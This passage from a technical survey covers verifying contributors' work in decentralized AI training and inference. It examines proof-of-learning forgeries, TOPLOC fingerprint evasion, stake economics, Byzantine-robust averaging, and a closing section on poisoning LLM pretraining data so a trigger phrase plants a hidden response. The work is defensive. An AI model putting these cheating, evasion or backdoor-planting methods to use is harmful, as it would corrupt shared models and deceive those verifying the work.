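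The repaired rule still leaves a forger some freedom. If the claimed and repeated movements have the same length, it accepts any claimed direction within 60 degrees of the repeated one. A stricter rule could narrow this range, but nobody has modeled the noise well enough to say how strict the rule can be without rejecting honest work.

### Does forging have to cost more than training?

The two attacks disprove this claim for the original test. No one yet knows whether it holds for a forger who must produce only genuine training steps.

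Fang and colleagues tried several ways to reach a known set of weights through genuine training, using less computation than the original run. They first looked for training images that would move a new model closer to the stolen one, but found none. Creating artificial images didn't work either, because lowering the loss tended to move the model away from the target. A custom optimizer brought the model closer, but it was still far from the target after using as much computation as honest training.

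These failures are some evidence that no low-compute route exists, but only for the methods tried. Proving that none exists would require showing that knowing the final weights doesn't help anyone reach them with less computation, which is an unsolved problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues did not examine distillation-based spoofing, where the forger has more freedom because a model with similar performance is good enough.

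### From finished models to a live run

Both attacks concerned stolen models. A contributor to a live run works under different conditions, which rule out some forgeries and make others easier.

| What a forger might exploit | Dispute over a finished model | One contributor's work in a live run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The forger chooses them | Everyone starts from the shared model |
| Training data | The verifier may not have seen it | The network can assign it |
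| Unusual settings | The forger can call them its own choice | The rules can fix them |
| Tolerance for noise | Available to the forger | Still available |
| Predictable checks | Available to the forger | Still available if the contributor knows them in advance |
| Final weights | The forger has to reach the stolen model | Any update that looks plausible will do |

The altered-image attack doesn't work against a network that assigns its own text, because the verifier would notice the changes. The attack based on tiny movements is also harder, because the rules can fix the step size and a contributor who barely changed the shared model would have little to submit. Gauntlet lets contributors change the settings to improve on them, which would give a forger more freedom if the network also required proof-of-learning.

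The tolerance, δ, is a greater concern. Suppose a contributor trains for 100 steps and saves a checkpoint every ten. The verifier repeats each interval from the contributor's checkpoint, so it doesn't detect errors from earlier intervals. A contributor who deviates by slightly less than δ in the same direction each time can finish about 10δ away from the honest result. This would help someone claim credit for a model in an ownership dispute, and in a live run it could change the model everybody is training.

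The size of the checkpoints is another obstacle. To repeat an interval from the middle of a contributor's work, the verifier needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Together these take up 120 gigabytes for a 10-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. Uploading them would take about four and a half hours on a 60-megabit home connection. On the slowest links INTELLECT-1 used, it would take 32 minutes, almost as long as the 38 minutes of training the upload would help to check.

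### Proving which data went into a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data, intended for regulators who need to know what a developer trained on. The developer might spend more on a forgery than it spent on training, so the method can't rely on forgery being expensive.

It has to make two kinds of lies difficult. In one, the developer finds a different set of data that would honestly lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues make this harder by having the developer commit to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In the other, the developer invents checkpoints that never came from the claimed data. To detect these, they use the fact that a language model briefly remembers what it has just read. They measure memorization of a passage as

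memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, memorization of a passage was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. A verifier can therefore test every checkpoint on a small sample of the claimed text without repeating the training. The full set of checks still includes some retraining, but it can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

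The verifier can use the same effect to set an upper limit on how much of the text a developer skipped. It measures how much memorization of unseen passages rose between two checkpoints and picks a cutoff that 10% of them fall below. It then checks what share of the claimed passages fall below that cutoff. If 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the text. If almost none do, the developer probably used nearly all of the text.

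Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text relies on the same short-lived memorization, but it can miss contributors who copy others' work and add a little training of their own. Estimating how much of the assigned text they used could catch them in a live run, although Choi and colleagues tested this on complete training runs, not on updates from separate contributors.

They describe their methods as not provably robust and expect to miss changes to only a few examples. The memory test also has trouble detecting extra data. If a contributor trained on all the assigned text and then on some of their own text that teaches a hidden behaviour, the model would still have memorised the assigned text.

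### Making cheating unprofitable

A network that pays for work may not need to catch every false step if cheating loses money on average. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system based on this principle. The network gives the prover a random seed that depends partly on the prover's identity and determines the order of the data. The prover divides the training into stages and publishes a hash of the checkpoint after each one. After the hashes are published, the verifier chooses some stages at random, asks for their checkpoints and repeats the training for those stages. Because the choice is random, a forger can't steer the checks towards honest stages, which was possible in the attack on the largest movements.

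Suppose honest training costs M and pays a reward of R, and a prover honestly trains a fraction ρ of the stages. If the verifier checks α stages, the chance of passing is about ρ^α. Without any fine or competition, the expected profit is

ρ^α × R − ρ × M

The table shows the result when the reward is twice the cost, in multiples of M.

| Share trained honestly | 1 stage checked | 5 stages checked | 10 stages checked |
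|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest training earns the most in every column, even when the verifier checks only one stage. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small image classifiers on CIFAR and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

This works only for contributors who care about the pay. If someone corrupts one stage out of 1,000 and the verifier checks 50, the verifier will miss the bad stage 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding other methods to detect sabotage.

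Zhao and colleagues also say that assigned seeds replace the tolerance that earlier attacks exploited. This is only partly true, because Jia and colleagues found large differences between training runs even when the data order was identical. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that machines may round differently, and propose high numerical precision with a very small tolerance. They ran their experiments on one computer with one type of graphics card, so they didn't test whether this would work among strangers with different hardware. Eliminating the differences requires software that produces identical bits on every machine.

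#### Paying verifiers to look

A verifier can cheat too, by approving proofs without checking them. If the system deters all cheating by provers, every proof is genuine, and a verifier who skips the checks makes no errors. But once verifiers stop checking, it becomes profitable for provers to cheat again. Economists and blockchain developers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Zhao and colleagues give verifiers a reason to check by having provers hide flags in their work. In the experiments, the prover flagged 20% of the training stages by running each with one of two alternative seeds, which does not harm the training. A verifier who repeats a flagged stage can tell which seed the prover used and earns a reward for reporting it, but loses money for a wrong report. Five verifiers check the same stages, and at least three must agree.

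Each verifier took 6.1% of the training time to check 50 of 1,000 stages, so five verifiers add about 30% to the total computation. Each also had to receive 658 megabytes of data to check a 163-megabyte CIFAR model.

### Checking during training

More recent methods check training as it happens. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check individual steps to catch hidden behaviours early. The auditor trains its own copies of the model with different random choices, measures how far apart they end up, and uses this noise to set the tolerance for differences. The method assumes that tampering starts with the first step, but a contributor could train honestly at first to build a reputation and tamper later.

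*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a much smaller record than a series of full checkpoints. After every step, it multiplies each block of weights by a fixed random matrix to condense it, then hashes the result. The hash at the end of one step has to match the one at the start of the next, so the trainer can't secretly replace the weights between steps. The software also repeats randomly chosen steps while training continues. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. These measurements are much better evidence for language models than tests on small image classifiers.

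Repeating randomly chosen steps is less effective over the short rounds of a decentralized run. If the software repeated 1% of steps, a trainer who falsified 500 would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but a contributor who falsified all 100 steps in a round would escape 37% of the time.

The repeated steps also run on the trainer's side, controlled by a program disguised to resist tampering. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers who want to certify their results, but a stranger in a permissionless network owns the computer, controls its operating system and may earn money by breaking the program.

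## Checking a computation by repeating part of it

A network doesn't have to trust software on a contributor's computer if someone else can repeat part of the work. However, two graphics processors often return slightly different numbers for the same calculation, even when both are run honestly. Changing a single bit changes the whole hash, so a checker can't compare two short hashes and treat any difference as proof of an error or a lie.

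### Why honest processors disagree

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. The order of additions can therefore change the sum. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the numbers between 256 and 512 come in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

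A GPU splits long sums among its cores and then combines the partial results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that change the order of addition, including the number of cores, the version of Nvidia's software and the number of processors sharing the work. Even on one machine, a model can produce slightly different values when it reads a passage all at once than when it generates the same passage token by token. The differences sometimes grow suddenly, as when two nearly equal numbers cancel out and one machine may get exactly zero while another gets a small remainder.

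However, these differences are not random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common inference software gives repeatable results if the checker knows enough about the original setup, and reproduced those results exactly without identical hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to replay an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary CPU, for both training and inference. The contributor doesn't have to change anything, but CPUs are much slower than GPUs at this work, so the method is best suited to checking small pieces of a computation.

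### Verde: finding the first disagreement

Gensyn, a decentralized-AI company, has developed a method that checks only a small piece of the work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client gives the same training job to at least two contributors and accepts their results if they match. If they don't, a referee, who may have very little computing power, finds the first operation where the results differ and repeats only that one.

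Suppose two contributors each train for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights.

1. Each has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, and sends the referee the 20 hashes.
2. The referee looks for the first pair of hashes that differ. If it is the seventh, the contributors agreed at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800.
3. Both repeat those 400 steps, this time sending a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps in which they diverged and send a hash after each one, which identifies the disputed step.
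4. Both repeat the disputed step and list all its operations in a fixed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The list includes the gradient calculation and the weight update.
5. The referee finds the first entry that differs. If the contributors agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee gets the inputs and does the calculation.

The referee can settle some disputes without any calculation. If one contributor used the wrong operation, the referee can see this from the client's description of the model. If the contributors disagree about an input, the referee can use the earlier hashes to tell which version is genuine.

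In this example, each contributor repeats 421 steps, or 5.3% of the job, and only if there is a dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Contributors need plenty of disk space, though, because twenty copies of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 640 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, not counting the optimizer's state.

#### One honest contributor

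Verde guarantees the right result if at least one of the contributors is honest. If they are all dishonest and submit different results, the referee rejects all but one and accepts a wrong result. If they all submit the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to settle.

Fake identities weaken Verde in a permissionless network. If one person controls 30% of the identities and the network gives each job to two identities at random, that person receives both copies about 9% of the time. A third copy reduces this to 2.7%, but then the network does all its training three times.

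#### The cost of identical bits

The referee can treat a difference as evidence of a fault only if honest machines produce identical bits. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps to ensure that they do. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and RepOps always adds its terms in the same order. It can still compute different entries at the same time, so large matrices keep the processor busier than small ones. The table shows how much longer programs took with RepOps than with standard software.

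| Model | Nvidia processor | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Training Llama-1B twice on A100s with RepOps would take about 3.3 times as much processor time as training it once without checks. On T4s it would take 9.5 times as much.

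These tests used 32-bit numbers because fewer processors follow a common rounding standard for 16-bit numbers. Large training runs usually use 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, so switching to 32 bits would add overhead that the table doesn't include. RepOps also worked only when each contributor used a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave the use of multiple GPUs per contributor to future work, but every contributor to INTELLECT-1 used at least eight.

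Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe a product that Gensyn has since built on RepOps. The product, which covers only inference, runs a supported model and produces a receipt along with the text so that another person can reproduce the output.

Another approach is to calculate at higher precision, round the results and record any rounding decision that could have gone either way. A checker who follows the same decisions should get the same bits. Arun and colleagues report that this adds only 20–40% to the training time of GPT-2, but produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The method also fails if an error is too large for the extra precision to absorb. *TAO* (2025, unrelated to Bittensor's token) gives each operation its own error limit, so results don't have to match bit for bit. A forger can still exploit these limits, as with the tolerance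 in proof-of-learning, but has much less room if they are tight.

#### Disputes take time

Many blockchain systems save work by accepting a result unless somebody challenges it. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that these systems often allow several days for challenges. Three days is longer than 100 of INTELLECT-1's rounds. By the time a referee ruled on a false update, the network would have averaged it into the model and kept training. The network could punish the contributor, but it would have to return to an old checkpoint to undo the damage.

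### TOPLOC: recognising the right model

INTELLECT-2's validators used TOPLOC to confirm that the right model had written each answer, a simpler task that doesn't require identical bits.

Just before predicting a token, a language model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. After every 32 tokens, the worker's software selects the 128 largest hidden values and records them as a polynomial that passes through 128 points, one for each value and its position. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so it adds no rounding errors. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and decoding requires one more two-byte number, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes. Storing all the hidden states for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 kilobytes.

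Large values make a better fingerprint because rounding affects them less. Ong and colleagues compared the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, across 2,000 queries. The exponent matched exactly for 99.2% of the 64 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

To check an answer, the validator feeds the whole text through the model in one pass and compares its own largest values with the fingerprint. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process existing tokens all at once.

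#### How well it works

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and the instruction-tuned version of INTELLECT-1. Every honest answer passed, even when the worker and validator used different processors (an A100 and a gaming card) or different software for part of the calculation. TOPLOC also caught every substitution, whether the answer came from another model, was computed with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, or was written under secret instructions, such as to always praise tacos.

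In the 32-bit test, the average difference in the values' digits never exceeded 180 for honest answers and was at least 27,892 for 16-bit answers, so the limit of 256 clearly separated the two. The gap between 16-bit and 8-bit answers was small, so a worker who used 8 bits instead of 16 might escape detection. Ong and colleagues set their limits after looking at the errors in some of these same tests, so a perfect score doesn't show how often an honest worker with unfamiliar hardware would fail.

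A worker could also generate the text with a small model and then run that text through the large model once to produce the fingerprints. The fingerprints would be genuine, so TOPLOC alone would accept them.

#### The extra checks in INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar and colleagues added a sampling check to catch this trick. When the large model generates an answer, it usually assigns a fairly high probability to the tokens it picks. An answer from a smaller model also contains many tokens to which the large model assigns a very low probability, and validators looked for these.

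They also checked how answers ended. Long answers take more computation, so a lazy worker might cut them short. An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker that the model had given a probability above 0.1. This prevents abrupt endings, but a worker could still stop whenever the probability rose just above 0.1, where an honest worker would stop only about one time in ten.

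To prevent workers from choosing easy problems, the software selected problems using a seed calculated from the worker's address, the training step and the number of files the worker had already submitted for that step. The validator could repeat the calculation and check whether the worker had answered the assigned problems.

Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Validators checked a random selection of the submitted work, usually within a minute. But the problem seed didn't fix the random choices made while generating an answer, so a worker could have generated several answers and submitted whichever it preferred. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later method in which the worker and verifier also share the seed for those choices. The method can reliably detect a wrong setup from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but at that size it tests the batch as a whole and can't identify which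 answer was at fault.

#### Why this doesn't verify training

TOPLOC's fingerprint covers only the forward pass, not the gradients or the weight update. A contributor could run the forward pass honestly, send a genuine fingerprint and attach a made-up pseudo-gradient.

The validator would also lack the weights it needs. During inference, everyone uses the same published model, but in DiLoCo each contributor's copy changes after the first local step. To check the hidden states at step 50, the validator would need the contributor's weights at that step, and would have to repeat the previous 49 steps to confirm those weights.

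TOPLOC would also lose its speed advantage, because training already processes whole passages at once and the validator can't save time by doing the same. Repeating only the forward pass would still take about a third as much computation as the full step, and would leave the gradients unchecked.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a contributor could prove that a calculation was correct without anyone repeating it. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without trusting a second contributor or a chip manufacturer. The proof can also hide private data, though this matters less in a run whose model and text are public.

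The contributor's software first rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values, so it can't change them later. It then responds to random checks that incorrect values would almost certainly fail. Matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a technique called sumcheck can test a sum of a million terms in 20 rounds.

The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the numbers in a proof can be 256 bits long, compared with 8 or 16 in ordinary AI calculations, and that the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

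*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) give further measurements. The developers used different hardware and settings, so the table shows only rough sizes.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
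| One fine-tuning step (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Size not given | 17–31 seconds |
| The loss on 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds |

Both fine-tuning methods train only a small add-on and leave the main model unchanged. Even so, Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA's proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. At that rate, proving one of INTELLECT-1's 38-minute rounds would take about 26 days. It would probably take longer in practice, because pretraining changes every weight.

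Proofs of inference have recently become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a given reply. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one H100. A network that asks strangers only to generate answers, as INTELLECT-2 did, might eventually use such proofs instead of TOPLOC. Pretraining is harder to prove because it also requires proofs of the gradients and weight updates. Because the weights keep changing, the prover also can't commit to them once and reuse that work, as it can for inference.

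Liang and colleagues' method proves a finished model's loss rather than its training. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. The measurements cover only the main operations of the model. The proven loss is similar to Gauntlet's LossScore, which a validator can already measure by running the model. In an open network, the technique might be more useful for checking the validators, who could use it to prove that the scores they post are genuine.

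A zero-knowledge proof relies on well-studied cryptography, but its users still have to trust that the equations describe the intended training. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also replace floating-point numbers with rounded whole numbers, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one an ordinary training program performs.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the program's memory and shields it from the computer's owner. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded. If that is the approved training software, other people can accept the results without repeating any work.

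Confidential computing adds far less delay than a proof. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured training on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Each step took 11–13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers, and all of the delay came from encrypting the data that passed between the GPUs. For inference, the delay was 1–3% with well-tuned software. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) independently found a delay of 4–8% on the older H100.

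Protection also blocks the fast route between a GPU's memory and the network card, which would slow down a contributor with several servers. It should hardly affect a contributor with one server who sends one compressed update per round.

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure, but its security depends on the manufacturer and on where the machine is. Chip makers don't promise full protection against people with physical access, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that such people can defeat the protection at modest cost. This is a serious weakness when strangers keep the machines at home. Some networks have responded by accepting only machines in known data centres, which may restore the protection but also brings back a form of whitelist.

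### How large a penalty random checks need

With any of these methods, a network can save work by checking only some submissions and confiscating the deposit of anyone who fails a check. Suppose a job pays 1 unit and costs an honest contributor 0.7, and the network checks 5% of jobs at random. Suppose also that cheating costs nothing and a check always detects it. A cheater who is checked then loses both the payment and the deposit, S.

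- An honest contributor makes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
- A cheat makes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × S on average.

Honest work is more profitable when 0.3 is greater than 0.95 − 0.05S, so the stake must exceed 13. In general, for a reward R, an honest cost c and a chance p of being checked, the condition is

S > c/p − R

| Share of jobs checked | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
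| 70% | 0 |

If each job is a 38-minute round, a stake of 13 is about eight hours' pay, which many contributors could afford. But that stake is enough only if the check catches every cheat it examines. If it catches only half, the stake has to exceed 27. Honest machines also don't always agree, so the check can fail honest work. If 10% of checks on honest work fail, a contributor with a stake of 13 loses an average of 0.07 per job, almost a quarter of their profit.

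Delays in checking create a larger problem. Suppose a contributor can submit 20 jobs before the first check result comes back, and the network can take the stake only once. Cheating on all 20 saves 14 units. At least one check catches the cheat with 64% probability, so the expected loss is about 8.3 units of stake and 1 unit of withheld pay. This is less than the 14 units saved, so cheating is profitable even though the stake is large enough to deter it on a single job. The network would have to increase the stake with the amount of unchecked work, or withhold pay until the checks are finished.

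A stake of 13 also does little to stop sabotage. It only makes cheating no more profitable than honest work, so someone who submits one damaging update without doing any training still earns 0.3 on average. The stake would have to exceed 19 for that person to expect a loss, and an attacker with another motive might accept that loss.

### What a correct computation leaves unproved

A perfect check would show that a contributor followed the instructions, but not that the instructions were good. In Verde, the client supplies the starting weights, the text and the training settings. If the text contains pages that teach the model a hidden response to a rare phrase, every honest contributor will compute the same harmful update, and the referee will confirm that they computed it correctly. The same will happen if the client chooses a step size so large that it ruins the model.

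Results from faulty software can also pass this kind of check. While preparing INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a standard tool for speeding up training made their models collapse, probably because it had generated one faulty piece of code, and they stopped using the tool. If every contributor had run that code, their results could have matched bit for bit.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties its proof to a declared dataset and rules for using it. An outsider can then be confident that the trainer used that dataset, but somebody still has to decide whether the data is safe. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, far too many for people to read, so developers of a similar run would have to rely on automatic filters and the reputation of whoever collected the text.

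The problem is worse if contributors can choose some of the text, as they can under Gauntlet. Someone could then train on poisoned text without breaking any rules and produce a valid proof of every step.

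## Harmful updates and robust averaging

A contributor can follow every rule and still send an update that damages the model. A network can contain the damage by limiting how far any one contributor can move the shared weights. A plain average sets no such limit. Robust averaging rules do, but nearly all of them assume that honest contributors send similar updates and outnumber the dishonest ones.

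### How one contributor can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine contributor can make a plain average come out as any update it wants. Suppose *n* contributors send V₁ to Vₙ, and the last one wants the average to be U. It sends

Vₙ = *n*U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

If an attacker sends *n*U minus the sum of the honest updates, the honest updates cancel out and the average of all *n* updates is *n*U / *n* = U. For example, if three honest contributors send 1, 2 and 3, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends 4 × (−5) − 6 = −26. Unequal weights don't prevent this, because the attacker can adjust for its own weight unless that weight is zero.

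An attacker must know everyone else's update to hit U exactly. Gauntlet's contributors can read one another's files, so whoever uploads last might be able to do this. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need this information and can just send a huge update.

The network could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this works against one attacker but not two. One attacker can send an update so far from the rest that it shifts the average of the whole group, and the other can send that shifted average, which the network then picks.

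### Four robust rules

The coordinate-wise median sorts the contributors' values for each weight separately and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of values. The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest.

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. It requires setting *f*, the largest number of bad contributors expected, in advance. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and it selects the update with the lowest total. Because these totals leave out the most distant updates, Krum defeats the pair of attackers described above.

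Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centered clipping. It starts from an estimate *v*, normally the result of the previous round, and measures how far each update xᵢ is from it. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ, then moves *v* by the average of the shortened differences:

*v* ← *v* + (1/*n*) × Σ (xᵢ − *v*) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − *v*‖)

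The bars denote the norm of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. An update can move *v* by at most τ/*n*, however large the update is.

| Rule | Bad contributors tolerated out of 20 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 9 | Honest values lie evenly around their average |
| Trimmed mean | As many as it drops from each end, up to 9 | The network has a good upper estimate of the number of bad contributors |
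| Krum | 8 | Honest updates are independent, come from the same kind of data and vary little |
| Centered clipping | 2 | Honest updates are similar, and the network chooses τ well |

"Tolerated" means something different in each row. With nine bad contributors, the median of each weight still lies between two honest values. Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction. Centered clipping has a proven limit on its error, but the limit is loose. With two bad contributors out of 20, it allows a result 20 times as far from the honest average as honest updates typically are from one another. Karimireddy and colleagues hadn't tried to tighten the limit, and the rule did much better in their experiments.

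Krum's condition on noise is also strict. If one of 20 contributors is bad, the formula requires the typical honest update to differ from the true gradient by less than 15% of the gradient's length. If eight are bad, the limit is 3.5%. Contributors can reduce the noise by using more text for each update, but halving the noise takes four times as much text.

No rule can guarantee a good result once more than half of the contributors are bad, because the honest contributors then look like outliers.

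### Twenty updates, one of them bad

Suppose 19 honest contributors each send an update of 1 for a weight, and an attacker sends −1,000. The table compares the plain mean, the median, centered clipping (with *v* starting at 1 and τ = 0.5) and a method similar to Covenant-72B's, which scales every update to the group's median length before averaging. The last column shows the results if one party registers enough identities to hold 11 of the 20 places and sends −1,000 from each.

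| Rule | 1 bad update | 11 bad updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −49 | −550 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | −1,000 |
| Median length, then mean | 0.9 | −100 |
| Centered clipping, first round | 0.975 | 0.725 |

All three defences work well against one attacker. Against 11 attackers, the median does worse than the plain mean, because both middle values now belong to attackers. Scaling to the median length also fails, because that length is now 1,000. The software enlarges the nine honest updates to 1,000, and the result is (9,000 − 11,000) / 20 = −100. A version that only shortened long updates would leave the honest ones at 1 and return −550, the same result as with no defence.

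Centered clipping seems to withstand the attack, but only for a while. Each round starts from the previous round's result, so the attacker can keep shifting the result. If everyone sends the same values every round, the result falls below zero in the 13th round, then drops by 0.05 per round until it settles close to −1,000.

### When honest contributors disagree

Some of these rules can fail without any attacker. If an odd number of contributors each send 1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is close to 0, but the median is always 1 or −1.

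Karimireddy and colleagues found a more realistic case with handwritten digits. They made each digit half as common as the one before and shared the images among 16 honest machines. The median and Krum kept selecting updates that suited the two most common digits, and the model never exceeded 75% accuracy, the share of those two digits in the data. The trimmed mean and centered clipping didn't have this limit. Text has many rare words and subjects, and Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution with the median and Krum for language tasks.

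Compression would make the median almost unusable. In Covenant-72B, each contributor sent 64 of every 4,096 entries in its update, and the rest counted as zero. With 20 contributors, the median for a weight would be zero unless at least ten of them sent values for that weight with the same sign. Taking the median would probably discard most of the training.

### Small deviations that add up

An attacker can also stay within the normal range of honest updates but bias each one slightly in the same direction. Suppose an honest update contains a random error of about 1, and the attacker adds a constant bias of 0.1. Nobody could detect the bias in one round, but it accumulates over time while the random errors partly cancel. After 10,000 rounds, the random errors add up to about 100 and the bias to 1,000.

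Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this defeats every rule that ignores what each contributor sent in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, and that more training doesn't remove the error.

To address this, each contributor sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient. Averaging over about 100 rounds shrinks the random error to roughly a tenth of its size, so it no longer masks a consistent bias in malicious updates. The experiments trained an image classifier on 25 machines, of which five were malicious, or 11 for one type of attack. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centered clipping did best in almost every test.

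This defence depends on contributors keeping the same identity. If a different group is malicious each round, every rule provably fails, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. A permissionless network doesn't do that, so an attacker with a bad history can pay for a new key and start again.

### Clipping combined with random checks

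Gorbunov and colleagues add random checks to centered clipping, so that an attacker who shifts the average slightly every round is eventually caught. Their method needs no trusted server.

1. A public random number determines which text or images each machine uses.
2. Each machine computes its gradient, splits it into as many pieces as there are machines, and publishes a hash of every piece.
3. Each machine collects one piece from everyone, combines the copies with centered clipping and returns the result. The others run a short random test to confirm that it combined them correctly.
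4. The machines jointly draw another random number, which selects one or more validators. Each validator repeats another machine's gradient instead of computing its own next one.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the disputed gradient and compares it with the published hashes. They then ban whichever of the two machines was wrong.

Machines are checked without advance notice. The hashes also show who contributed what, which nobody could tell in INTELLECT-1's ring because machines passed on partial sums.

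Sometimes a machine refuses to send its data, and the others can't tell who is at fault. In that case any machine can remove another, but it has to leave as well. A malicious minority can't gain a majority this way, because it loses a member for every honest machine it removes. Seven attackers in a group of 16 could still remove seven honest machines, leaving only two machines in the group.

In the main experiment, 16 machines, seven of them malicious, trained an image classifier that normally reaches 93.5% accuracy. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then sent one of six kinds of false gradient at every step. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. This fits a simple estimate that the last attacker should be banned after about 37 steps on average if one validator per step checks a random machine and malicious validators stay silent.

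With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from five kinds of attack. Recovering from the sixth, in which the attackers coordinated small deviations, required two validators, or one-eighth of the group's computing power. Without attackers, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%. The other robust rules failed against most of the attacks, and the coordinate-wise median didn't work even without attackers.

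Gorbunov and colleagues also pretrained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines, seven of which were malicious. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining from scratch would have taken.

These are the best results for a group that is almost half malicious, but they would be hard to reproduce in a current open run. The hashes match only if every machine produces identical bits, which different graphics cards rarely do. The method also checks one gradient at a time, whereas a Covenant-72B update covers 30 local steps and depends on the contributor's private buffer.

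### Poisoned text and hidden responses

Random checks, like any check on the computation, don't help if the training text itself contains the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

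The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Without the phrase, the models produced normal text.

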